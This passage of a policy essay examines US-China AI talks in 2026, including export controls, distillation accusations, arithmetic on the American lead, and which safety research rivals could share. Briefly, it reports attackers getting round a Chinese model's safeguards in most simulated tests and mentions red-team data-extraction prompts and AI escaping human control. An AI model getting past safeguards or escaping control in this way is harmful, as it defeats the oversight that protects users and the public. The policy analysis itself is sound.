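Hawks have a better argument about time, which Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat now doing research at the think tank GovAI, describes in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*. Long negotiations tend to delay changes to existing policy, and China sometimes wants that delay. Trivium thinks Chinese officials will tolerate the present controls as long as Washington doesn't suddenly tighten them. If American officials put off new controls to avoid upsetting the talks, China gains time to build up its chip industry without having to ask for anything.

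China has used dialogues as leverage before. In 2022 it suspended talks on climate change and several military and police matters because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. In a September 2026 statement, its commerce ministry both offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies over distillation (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

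Washington can avoid being stalled by talks if it is willing to let them end. McGuire would tighten export controls while the talks continue. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep controls off the agenda, and Kimmel would leave them to the economic channels that already handle them. China could still walk out in protest, but the United States would lose little if the talks were only a modest exchange of warnings. An American president would be more tempted to give way if the talks were close to producing a treaty the president badly wanted.

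### What safety experts could give away

Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that an AI channel with China would probably involve intellectual property theft. How much China could take would depend on what the Americans brought to the talks, and even safety research carries some risk. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains that many methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable.

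One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company trains the model to give answers that earn better ratings. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but RAND notes that it could just as well teach the model to promote Communist Party ideology. American companies published the basic method years ago, so talks could leak only unpublished improvements to it.

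A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks is a more serious example. It needs a set of hacking tasks and a way to score the results. A company that obtained both could train its own model to hack by having it attempt the tasks thousands of times and rewarding each success. This matters for the new dialogue because Bessent expects the two countries to exchange testing practices.

RAND's other example is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal workings to learn how it produces its answers and, they hope, whether it is safe. In a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs, which are particularly valuable to companies short of chips.

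American officials could reduce these risks by deciding in advance how much detail to give. Singer would discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave. He would not reveal the prompts red teams use to extract sensitive data, or the specialised biological knowledge that developers feed into models. He would also ask AI companies to help officials work out what is safe to share, while allowing for the companies' own interests. MacCarthy and Schonander would include alignment and control techniques in the exchange. By RAND's reasoning, sharing those techniques is riskier than comparing how each country organises its tests.

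A method for controlling AI could help China's army even if it adds nothing to a model's abilities, because people use a technology more when they trust it. RAND compares this to better brakes, which let a driver go faster. If AI became easier to control, Chinese commanders might put it into weapons while it was still unreliable.

American officials faced the same problem with permissive action links, locks that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It refused to share it with Pakistan because officials feared that Pakistan would then feel safe enough to keep its weapons at higher readiness, which would increase the overall danger.

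The Soviet case shows that a country can sensibly make its main rival's weapons safer. But a lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, and few AI methods separate safety from capability so clearly. The Pakistani case is a warning that even a pure safety device can be dangerous if it changes how its owner behaves. RAND also thinks that earlier contact between American and Soviet experts made the sharing possible, and that the lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. That is a reason to start talks before there is any safety technology to share.

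RAND accepts the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, but replies that even a few months' delay could be important if AI progress speeds up. The objection has grown somewhat stronger since January 2025, because China has less to learn from an American test if it already has a comparable one. Singer says that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, with results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found similar to his company's.

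RAND itself recommends favouring non-technical subjects, such as how to report incidents, how to manage risks inside a company, and which abilities should count as red lines. The United States might be the one to learn about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it, while American policymakers were still discussing how to do it.

### Spying and copying

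Besides official talks, academics and retired officials from the two countries meet in unofficial dialogues, which diplomats call track two. Kimmel cites a count by the organisation Concordia AI of 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries. American officials allege that China sends spies to these meetings, according to ChinaTechNews, which names neither the officials nor anything that a spy obtained. The allegation is still plausible. Retired officials are unlikely to be carrying a company's unpublished code, but an intelligence officer might use a conference to befriend someone with access to it.

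Talks can also give the United States information about China. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, defended official talks partly for this reason. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports her saying that talks show where China is going with AI and what its successes and failures are, and that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good answer to the hawks, but Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send delegates who recite prepared statements. If Center's description of Geneva is right, Americans would learn much less from such a meeting than Chu hopes.

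There is far more evidence of copying outside the talks. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024 and using the answers to train their own. The agencies said the companies got round regional restrictions by buying access through resellers, sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and using a grey market of go-betweens called "transfer stations". They described this distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it. A White House memo in April had not accused Beijing of endorsing the copying.

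The advisory says DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until the end of September. The main accusation doesn't depend on that date, and American companies have made similar complaints. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic said that some Chinese companies had passed their users' requests to Claude and kept the exchanges as training data.

China's commerce ministry denied wrongdoing and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, so the dispute is about breaking American companies' terms of use. In the Chinese text of its statement, the ministry described some of those terms, including broad regional restrictions, as unfair conditions imposed by companies with too much market power.

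None of this copying needed a diplomatic meeting. It continued throughout 2025, when the two governments held no official AI talks, and cancelling talks would not have closed any reseller's account. The agencies recommend three immediate measures, all for AI companies: detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive, and share intelligence with one another. To show that talks help copying, a critic would need a case in which a Chinese delegate learned something at a meeting and a company then used it, and none of these accusations includes such a case.

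The copying shows how much Chinese companies want what American companies have, and American delegates should assume that anything useful they say will reach those companies. Leaks would matter even though China can already copy the models, because distillation gives a company a model's answers but reveals much less about how its developers trained it. A careless engineer could reveal some of those training methods.

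### How much lead a slowdown would cost

The claim that a slowdown would help China catch up is easier to examine with some arithmetic. Let L be the American lead in months, and suppose that both countries agree to stop development for T months. The United States stops completely, but China secretly continues at a fraction f of its normal speed. China then makes f × T months of progress during the pause, so

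remaining lead = L − f × T

If the United States leads by eight months, as McGuire puts it, a secret Chinese programme running at half its normal speed during a one-year pause would cut that lead to two months. At a tenth of normal speed, it would cut the lead to 6.8 months. The table gives the remaining lead for other cases, and a negative number means China has overtaken the United States.

| China's secret speed | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause |
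|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| One tenth | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| One quarter | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| One half | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| Full speed | 2 | −4 | −16 |

The bottom row also describes a pause by the United States alone, which many hawks have in mind when they warn against slowing down. Under an agreement, China could work at full speed only if it hid its whole AI industry. To erase the lead during a year-long pause, it would have to maintain at least two-thirds of its normal speed.

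Nobody knows what f would be. A secret project would have only a fraction of China's chips, but better algorithms could make up for some of the missing ones, so a project with a tenth of the chips might move at considerably more than a tenth of the speed.

If Chinese companies depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies say, they could catch up quickly by copying models that American companies had released before the pause. Their progress would then probably slow, because there would be no newer American models to copy. A secret programme might therefore erase much of the American lead without putting China far in front. A hawk could reasonably reply that losing the lead is bad enough, especially if AI systems were close to improving themselves and a few months had become decisive.

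Early detection would limit the loss. If the United States detects a half-speed programme after six months and resumes work at once, it still has a five-month lead, even if the agreement was supposed to last two years. If American companies need another two months to restart, the lead falls to four months. Better inspections would help by forcing a secret project to stay small and by exposing it sooner.

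If both countries openly slowed to half speed, the lead would not shrink. China would still have eight months of ordinary progress to make up, which would take 16 months at half speed.

Talks with no pause attached don't reduce the US lead in this way either, because American companies can keep training models throughout. Talks could still reduce the lead if Washington postponed tighter export controls for their sake, but that would be a separate decision, and officials could instead tighten controls while the talks continued.

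Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, calls the assumption that China would carry on while America slowed down "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. He sounds as certain as the hawks who predict the opposite, but neither prediction has been tested.

### The same suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials and newspapers accuse the United States of using safety in much the same way. Sullivan says they naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions for containing China.

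The newspaper had a point. Amodei wrote that setting a global pace for AI would require China's cooperation, but in the same essay he wanted to keep China short of advanced chips. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request that China stop while it is behind and remain behind.

A year-long pause looks worse from China's side. If both countries honored it, China would still be eight months behind at the end. If China complied while American companies secretly worked at half speed, the gap would grow to 14 months. Because even an honest pause would preserve America's lead, China has a reason to dislike the proposal even if it trusts the United States completely.

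Some Americans are just as suspicious of China's motives for talking about safety. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated concerns are a performance intended "to make the Americans look bad". But the alarm in *Qiushi* about AI escaping human control is hard to explain as a performance for Americans, since the journal is written mainly for Party members. Still, each government has some grounds for suspicion. The Americans who went to Geneva to discuss runaway AI heard Chinese complaints about chips, and the best-known American call for a slowdown came with plans to hold China back. Following McGuire's advice to hold talks while tightening export controls as far as possible would probably strengthen Beijing's belief that the talks are a trap.

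## Building a larger lead before negotiating

McGuire thinks Beijing will want a serious agreement only once it has lost hope of catching up, so he would widen the American lead before negotiating limits. Amodei has also wanted a bigger lead, but because he thinks it would give American companies time to make their own models safe.

### The lead as time for safety work

In his early 2025 interview with Schneider, Amodei said he was still worried about a race, but most of all about a close one. If the two countries were level, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could risk stopping to be careful. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead.

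A country can get further ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected America to do some of both, but noted that the more it speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. He liked export controls because they slow China down without rushing anyone in America. He said the plan might prove futile.

His example depends heavily on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies stop advancing for six months to work on safety while Chinese companies continue at full speed:

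| American lead at the start | Lead after six months of safety work |
|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | 12 months |
| 8 months (McGuire's estimate) | 2 months |
| 3 months (a December 2026 estimate) | China is 3 months ahead |

American companies could slow down rather than stop completely. Working at half speed for six months to take extra care would shorten their lead by three months, but that would still eliminate a three-month lead. Amodei proposed using a quarter of a two-year lead, or six months. A quarter of an eight-month lead is two months, and a quarter of a three-month lead is about three weeks, which is very little time for a problem he considers hard. No one knows whether even six months would be enough, since he offered the figure only as an illustration.

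### Maximum pressure

McGuire sees three ways to make China negotiate in good faith. Washington could loosen export controls and let China catch up. It could tighten them as far as possible, which he calls "maximum pressure". Or it could leave things as they are and wait for a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis to change Beijing's priorities.

McGuire rejects loosening the controls because the United States would then have to hope that China kept the agreement and didn't turn its stronger AI against America. He rejects waiting for a scare because the scare might be a catastrophe. He therefore favors maximum pressure, which means closing the routes by which Chinese companies can currently get computing power. They can buy some American chips, rent others through cloud services, smuggle them through third countries, or have chips made with American equipment. McGuire thinks that closing these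 routes could increase the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24.

In his account, Beijing would then fear American AI and be unable to match it. Beijing would therefore welcome even modest limits on American development, and would keep its side of the agreement for fear of being caught and punished.

Something a little like this happened when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments enough that they revived their dialogue. But China had been open to talks long before Mythos, and a limit is much harder to agree on than talks.

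McGuire's list also leaves out a fourth option, which is for Washington to keep its present controls and negotiate a limit that each side can verify. He doesn't consider it because he thinks verification is impossible, but someone who finds verification more promising could still choose it.

His plan also conflicts with Amodei's. McGuire wants Beijing to see a lead that is wide and growing fast, whereas Amodei wanted to use part of the lead to work on safety. During those six months Beijing would see the lead shrinking and might conclude that it could catch up. The United States could follow one plan and then the other, but it can't use the same months of lead for both.

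### A coalition of democracies

Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, developed the idea of a lead into a plan for an alliance of democracies. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI, pool intelligence and spread the economic benefits. Each member would have to reject the use of AI for mass repression.

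The plan addresses China's ability to get around purely American controls by buying from other countries. The Dutch and Taiwanese companies that dominate chip-making are regulated by their own governments, so American rules work much better if those governments enforce them too.

Amodei wants the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying outside to draw in more and more countries, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. China could in principle join too, but the condition about repression would probably keep it out, at least under its present leaders, because the Party uses technology to maintain its control. Amodei writes that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but Chinese officials would probably read the offer as a demand for a different system of government.

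He also has a military reason for this. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Even McGuire hopes for a much smaller lead than three years.

Both men's proposals would help Anthropic by leaving its Chinese competitors with fewer chips. That is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and McGuire, who works at a think tank, makes much the same case.

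### How big the lead is

McGuire's figure of eight months matches a finding by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind the best American models.

Most other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this roughly compares the two countries. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and Epoch AI used general indexes that combine many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months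 behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combined 17 tests and separated those with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Who measured the gap | What they tested | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | A range of abilities | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
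| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The kind of test explains much of the spread. Scores on secret questions are probably a better guide, because developers can prepare for a public test and its questions can end up in training data by accident. Chinese models also do worse at hacking than at most other things. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on general ability when it came out. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a study in which it scored 32.2 percent on hacking, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

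Estimates of the lead also depend on when they are made. Raschka measured the time since a public closed model first matched the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model. The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download, and 93 days by 3 December, although neither model had changed. An estimate made just after a strong Chinese release will therefore show a smaller gap than one made just before.

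All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lead is bigger than the public one. The private models would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

It isn't clear whether the lead is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general ability of around three months in October 2025, which had grown to four by the following May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the smallest on record, but this figure can't be converted into months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models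 may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

This uncertainty makes it hard to say whether America could spend six months on safety work without falling behind. It could just about do so at the top of the range, but would fall behind at the bottom.

### From chips to months

Estimates of computing power vary even more. The blogger Scott Alexander collected several in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He put America's total computing power at ten times China's, and took projections of what each country would add in 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

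| What the estimate covers | American advantage |
|---|---|
| Chinese production against American firms' computing power, 2026 (McGuire) | About 50 to 1 |
| Total computing power, 2025 (Alexander) | About 10 to 1 |
| Computing power each country can use, 2026 (ChinaTechNews) | About 7 to 1 |
| New computing power in 2026 if China smuggles nothing | 31 to 1 |
| The same, with smuggling at the usual rate | 10 to 1 |
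| The same, if America also sells China advanced chips | About 2 to 1 |

Production figures make China look weakest because they leave out foreign chips. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva and now heads national security work at Anthropic, gave the Senate an even more lopsided comparison in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He wrote that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that manufacturers probably made around a hundred times as many. Multiplied together, those figures give an advantage of 400 to 1, but the factor of a hundred was a rough guess from officials' testimony earlier in 2025.

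McGuire's plan amounts to raising the usable advantage from roughly 7 to 1 towards the production figure of 50 to 1. He expects this to add 10 to 16 months to the lead. If each sevenfold increase in the advantage adds the same number of months, going from 7 to 1 to 49 to 1 would double the lead, from eight months to 16 or from three months to six. If the lead is now eight months, McGuire's 18 months is optimistic but not absurd.

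Alexander estimated that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, so an advantage of 7 to 1 should already give 10 to 20 months. That is longer than almost anyone has measured. Measured leads are probably shorter because Chinese companies copy American models and new methods spread quickly between countries. If so, chip controls will do less than expected unless American companies also stop the copying.

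A bigger lead would also take time to build. If tighter controls cut Chinese progress to half the American speed, the lead would grow by half a month every month. Adding 10 to 16 months to the lead would take 20 to 32 months. If Washington had started in May 2026, it would have reached McGuire's target between January 2028 and January 2029.

That may be too late. In the interview with Schneider, Amodei expected the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and in September 2026 he warned of a possible disaster within six months. Delay would also make any eventual agreement less stable and harder to verify. The hawks' best answer is that the lead might grow much faster if American companies used AI to speed up their research while Chinese companies lacked the chips to do the same.

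### Whether the controls would hold

Amodei thought export controls could stop China from acquiring a million chips, because a purchase on that scale would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide. He never thought they could keep out every chip. He told Schneider that he expected smugglers to get tens of thousands, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds.

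That now looks optimistic. Epoch AI attributes over a million untraced chips to China, and these are only part of what China has. Some may be Chinese-made or legally imported, so the figure doesn't measure smuggling, but it suggests that China already has enough chips for a serious AI programme, whatever the US government does next.

Enforcement has also been weak. According to Alexander, the American agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling had about $50 million a year to spend on it. McGuire says the loopholes are a policy choice that Washington can reverse. That is true, but Washington keeps leaving them open. Chhabra urged the Senate in December 2025 to resist sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, but the government later allowed them.

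Any lead based on chips will probably shrink. Amodei thought China would catch up in chip-making over 10 to 15 years. China already has far more electricity to run data centres than the United States. Chhabra told the Senate that it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States added. Hawks accept this and say that only the next few years matter. If they are right, a lead that runs out in the 2030s is long enough, as long as someone uses it before then.

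### Whether anyone would spend it on safety

Several competing companies share a national lead. In early 2025, Amodei counted three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier. Even if the United States led China by two years, a company that stopped for six months would lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one overtook it.

Amodei's answer is legislation. He told Schneider that American companies all have to obey the same law, whereas no law binds both the United States and China. In his June 2026 essay, he proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and the automation of AI research. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The state laws Anthropic had backed until then, in California,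 New York and Illinois, mainly required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

Rules of this kind need not shrink the lead much. Alexander estimated that testing a model for dangerous abilities would cost a company about $25 million, perhaps a thousandth of what it might spend training its next large model. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for staff, complexity and delay, which gives 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for later demands such as outside audits and checks on where chips are. An American model ten times as large as China's best would then be about 9.8 times as large. He counts a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years, so the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days.

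Some of the rules might even extend the lead. Alexander points out that security standards meant to stop an AI from escaping also make it harder for Chinese spies to steal the model, and that keeping track of chips would expose smugglers. He finds it odd that some of the people who say safety rules will let China win also support selling it chips, which would reduce America's lead far more than the rules would.

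This is a good argument for modest regulation, and it doesn't depend on a bigger lead. But it doesn't show that companies could spend six months on safety work without losing too much of their lead, because Alexander estimated only the delay from disclosure and testing rules. If tests showed a model to be dangerous and nobody knew how to fix it, the law would have to hold companies back for much longer than six days.

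Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is one real example of a lead that improved safety somewhat. The company's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it first released the model only to trusted security experts, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The experts used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had similarly strong abilities and that attackers could get round its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique.

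Those five months were valuable, and the defenders wouldn't have had them without an American lead. But Anthropic kept developing better models while it delayed the release of one. By Raschka's dates, it had released Claude Fable 5 by June and Fable 5.1 by early September. Giving defenders a head start therefore used up little of the lead, whereas Amodei's six months would mean deliberately giving up part of the lead over China.

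Political support for slowing down looks doubtful, even with a larger lead. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 because he wanted to keep the lead. A larger lead would weaken the argument that any pause lets China win, and some politicians might then accept one. Others would value the lead even more and refuse to give up any of it. Unless Congress passes a law that forces companies to use the extra time for safety, there is little reason to assume they will.

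### How Beijing might respond

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one country takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees those steps as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. Americans may see chip controls as a way to gain time for safety, but Chinese officials see a rival trying to keep them weak while it builds what could be a decisive weapon. They can't tell from outside whether the Americans will use the time to be careful.

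McGuire intends maximum pressure to make Beijing view American AI as "posing a profound risk to its national security", because he expects a frightened government to negotiate. But fear could also lead to sabotage. In Delaney's analysis, China attacks American AI projects because it expects to lose nearly all its power, and a two-year American lead would make that expectation more reasonable than an eight-month lead does. McGuire doesn't explain why the same fear would lead Beijing to negotiate rather than sabotage power cables.

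Hawks reply that China is already trying as hard as it can, so pressure is unlikely to make it try harder. Chhabra cites a Politburo meeting in April 2025 at which Xi told officials to face up to the gap in AI and seize the initiative. Alexander finds it too clever to argue that America should keep its lead modest because a big one would make China panic and put far more effort into chips. He objects that this means giving up a lead now in the hope of a bigger one later. He also doubts that China would stop developing its own chips just because it could buy foreign ones.

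The reply is convincing about chips but much less convincing about sabotage, where China could do far more than it appears to be doing now.

The history of nuclear weapons counts against McGuire's view that a large American lead would make Beijing want limits. The United States has long had many times as many warheads as China, yet China kept refusing to negotiate and built up its own stockpile. The Soviet Union signed a test ban in 1963, when it was well behind, but it accepted limits on the number of its long-range missiles only in 1972, after it had roughly caught up. McGuire could answer that China never found the American advantage unbearable because a few hundred warheads are enough to deter an attack, and that a large gap in AI might feel quite different, which is possible but has not been observed.

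A government that is behind also has a reason to refuse a deal that would keep it behind. McGuire answers that China would sign if it expected to fall further behind. If the American lead were 24 months, a limit that held it there would be a good deal for China if Beijing expected the lead to grow to 36 months, but a bad one if it expected the lead to shrink to 12.

But the United States would make the same calculation in reverse. If both governments expect the lead to grow from 24 months to 36, Washington gives up 12 months of advantage by signing an agreement that freezes it. As long as the two governments agree about where the gap is heading and care only about its size, no limit that freezes it can suit them both. Washington would have to want something else from the agreement, such as protection from terrorists with biological weapons or from an AI that nobody controls. China might want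 that protection too, even if it were less than two years behind.

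## Cooperation that requires little trust

An agreement that doesn't limit AI development avoids this problem, because neither government has to give up part of a lead or promise to stay behind. Some advocates of cooperation therefore look for measures that would do the United States little harm if China cheated, or that involve no commitments it could break. Most of these measures involve sharing some safety research, comparing how each country tests its models, or warning each other when something goes wrong.

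### Which research is safe to share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four kinds of technical work that rivals such as the United States and China might do together. Bucknall and colleagues start from four dangers:

- Safety research could make AI more capable for everyone, which a country would regret if it had hoped to have the new abilities to itself.
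- Working together could help the country that is behind more than the one that is ahead.
- Researchers might have to reveal secrets about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's networks, for example, they need to know a lot about those networks.
- A partner could abuse its access, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both countries use.

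They conclude that research on verification and the writing of common protocols are easier to share than computing infrastructure and methods for testing models.

| Kind of work | Example | What could go wrong | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used | Engineers may reveal details of chips or of data-centre security | The tool checks a claim and doesn't improve the model |
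| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country may push standards that favour its own companies | Both sides write down only what they already know |
| Infrastructure | A shared cluster of computers for safety research | A partner may use it to build something dangerous | Each side can see more of what the other is doing |
| Testing methods | A set of tasks that measures hacking ability | A rival may use the tests to improve its own models | The partners can choose less sensitive subjects, such as biased answers |

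A country that helps design a verification tool could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also think joint work helps, because a government is more likely to trust a tool that its own engineers helped build. The Open Skies Treaty dealt with similar suspicions about surveillance flights. Its members agreed on which sensors to allow and how much detail they could record, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

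Testing methods are riskier because a trick for measuring a model's abilities can also increase them. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A joint test may also require giving the partner privileged access to the model.

This ranking is based on reasoning about each kind of work, with some historical examples. It leaves out the benefits, which matters because the safest subjects may also be the least useful. A shared definition of an incident, for example, doesn't prevent any incidents. Verification research looks like the best choice on the list because it is fairly safe and would also address McGuire's complaint that nobody could check an agreement.

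Older kinds of cooperation helped China a great deal, as hawks can point out, but the benefits went both ways. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that American joint ventures gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. The first head of Microsoft's research laboratory in China, which opened in 1998, later founded a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015, a team at the same laboratory introduced a method that advanced AI everywhere. American and Chinese academics still write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries, so refusing to hold official talks would not end technical contact.

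### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher who remarked on the *Qiushi* essay, asks for even less. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he argues that strong binding agreements are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer because it thinks its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to compare dangers and methods, but neither government would take on obligations to the other.

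Neither country has agreed to slow down, so a Chinese company that trained a larger model the day after a meeting would not be breaking an agreement. Nor would the United States have slowed down because it believed China had.

Sheehan hopes contact will make the systems built in both countries safer. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety or capability that precisely before deciding what to share, and a small gain in capability may be worth more to a country short of chips. Sheehan accepts that officials would have to watch the balance closely. If the details proved too risky to share, he would have them discuss only their general approach to testing.

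Sheehan also thinks American officials could borrow some of the technical methods China uses to regulate AI. China requires companies to register and test their models, and it has rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots. He says China built this system without dramatically slowing innovation, but he doesn't want America to copy all of it, much of which conflicts with free speech and limits on state power.

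The other purpose is to let each side know what the other is doing. Without information, Sheehan writes, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. He thinks a long conversation with a Chinese official shows whether the official's colleagues have studied a danger and worked on safeguards, though he doesn't expect Americans to believe an official who says that Beijing takes the danger "very seriously". Americans would gain confidence in how well China understands the problem, which is different from trusting its intentions.

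How much each side learns from talks depends on who attends. American officials at the 2024 Geneva talks learned little from a Chinese delegation that wanted to talk about chips. Better information may also not be reassuring. If American officials discovered that Chinese companies barely tested their most powerful models, they would have more reason to race.

Sheehan rules out offering China looser export controls in return for more safety work, because he thinks a government that treats that work as a concession will do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials only want to bargain, he would end the discussion.

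### The official dialogue in 2026

The two governments have since tried something close to this. Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart talks on AI but did not set up a formal dialogue at the time, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The talks began in New York on 20 September, when Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng.

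China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The same round of talks covered tariffs and the extension of a trade truce. Bessent left export controls out of his proposal for an alert system, but it is hard to keep safety separate from trade bargaining when the same people handle both. Neither man is an AI specialist, so it is also harder for each side to judge how well the other understands the dangers.

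After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and said the next exchange would take place by November. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately cautioned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Straits Times reported that Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails.

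China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Officials who disagree about global rules can still compare testing methods, but they would find it harder to agree on anything that other countries had to join.

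Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare testing practices and ways of keeping human judgment in command of AI. China's public summary did not list these subjects, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Testing methods are an odd place to start by Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning, because they are among the riskier things to share. A common definition of an incident is among the safest, but the governments have not published one. The subjects Bessent named did not include joint research on verification.

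### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The clearest result was the understanding on military AI, which Bessent described on American television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he gave two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. An army that let machines choose individual targets could comply with the second version but would probably violate the first.

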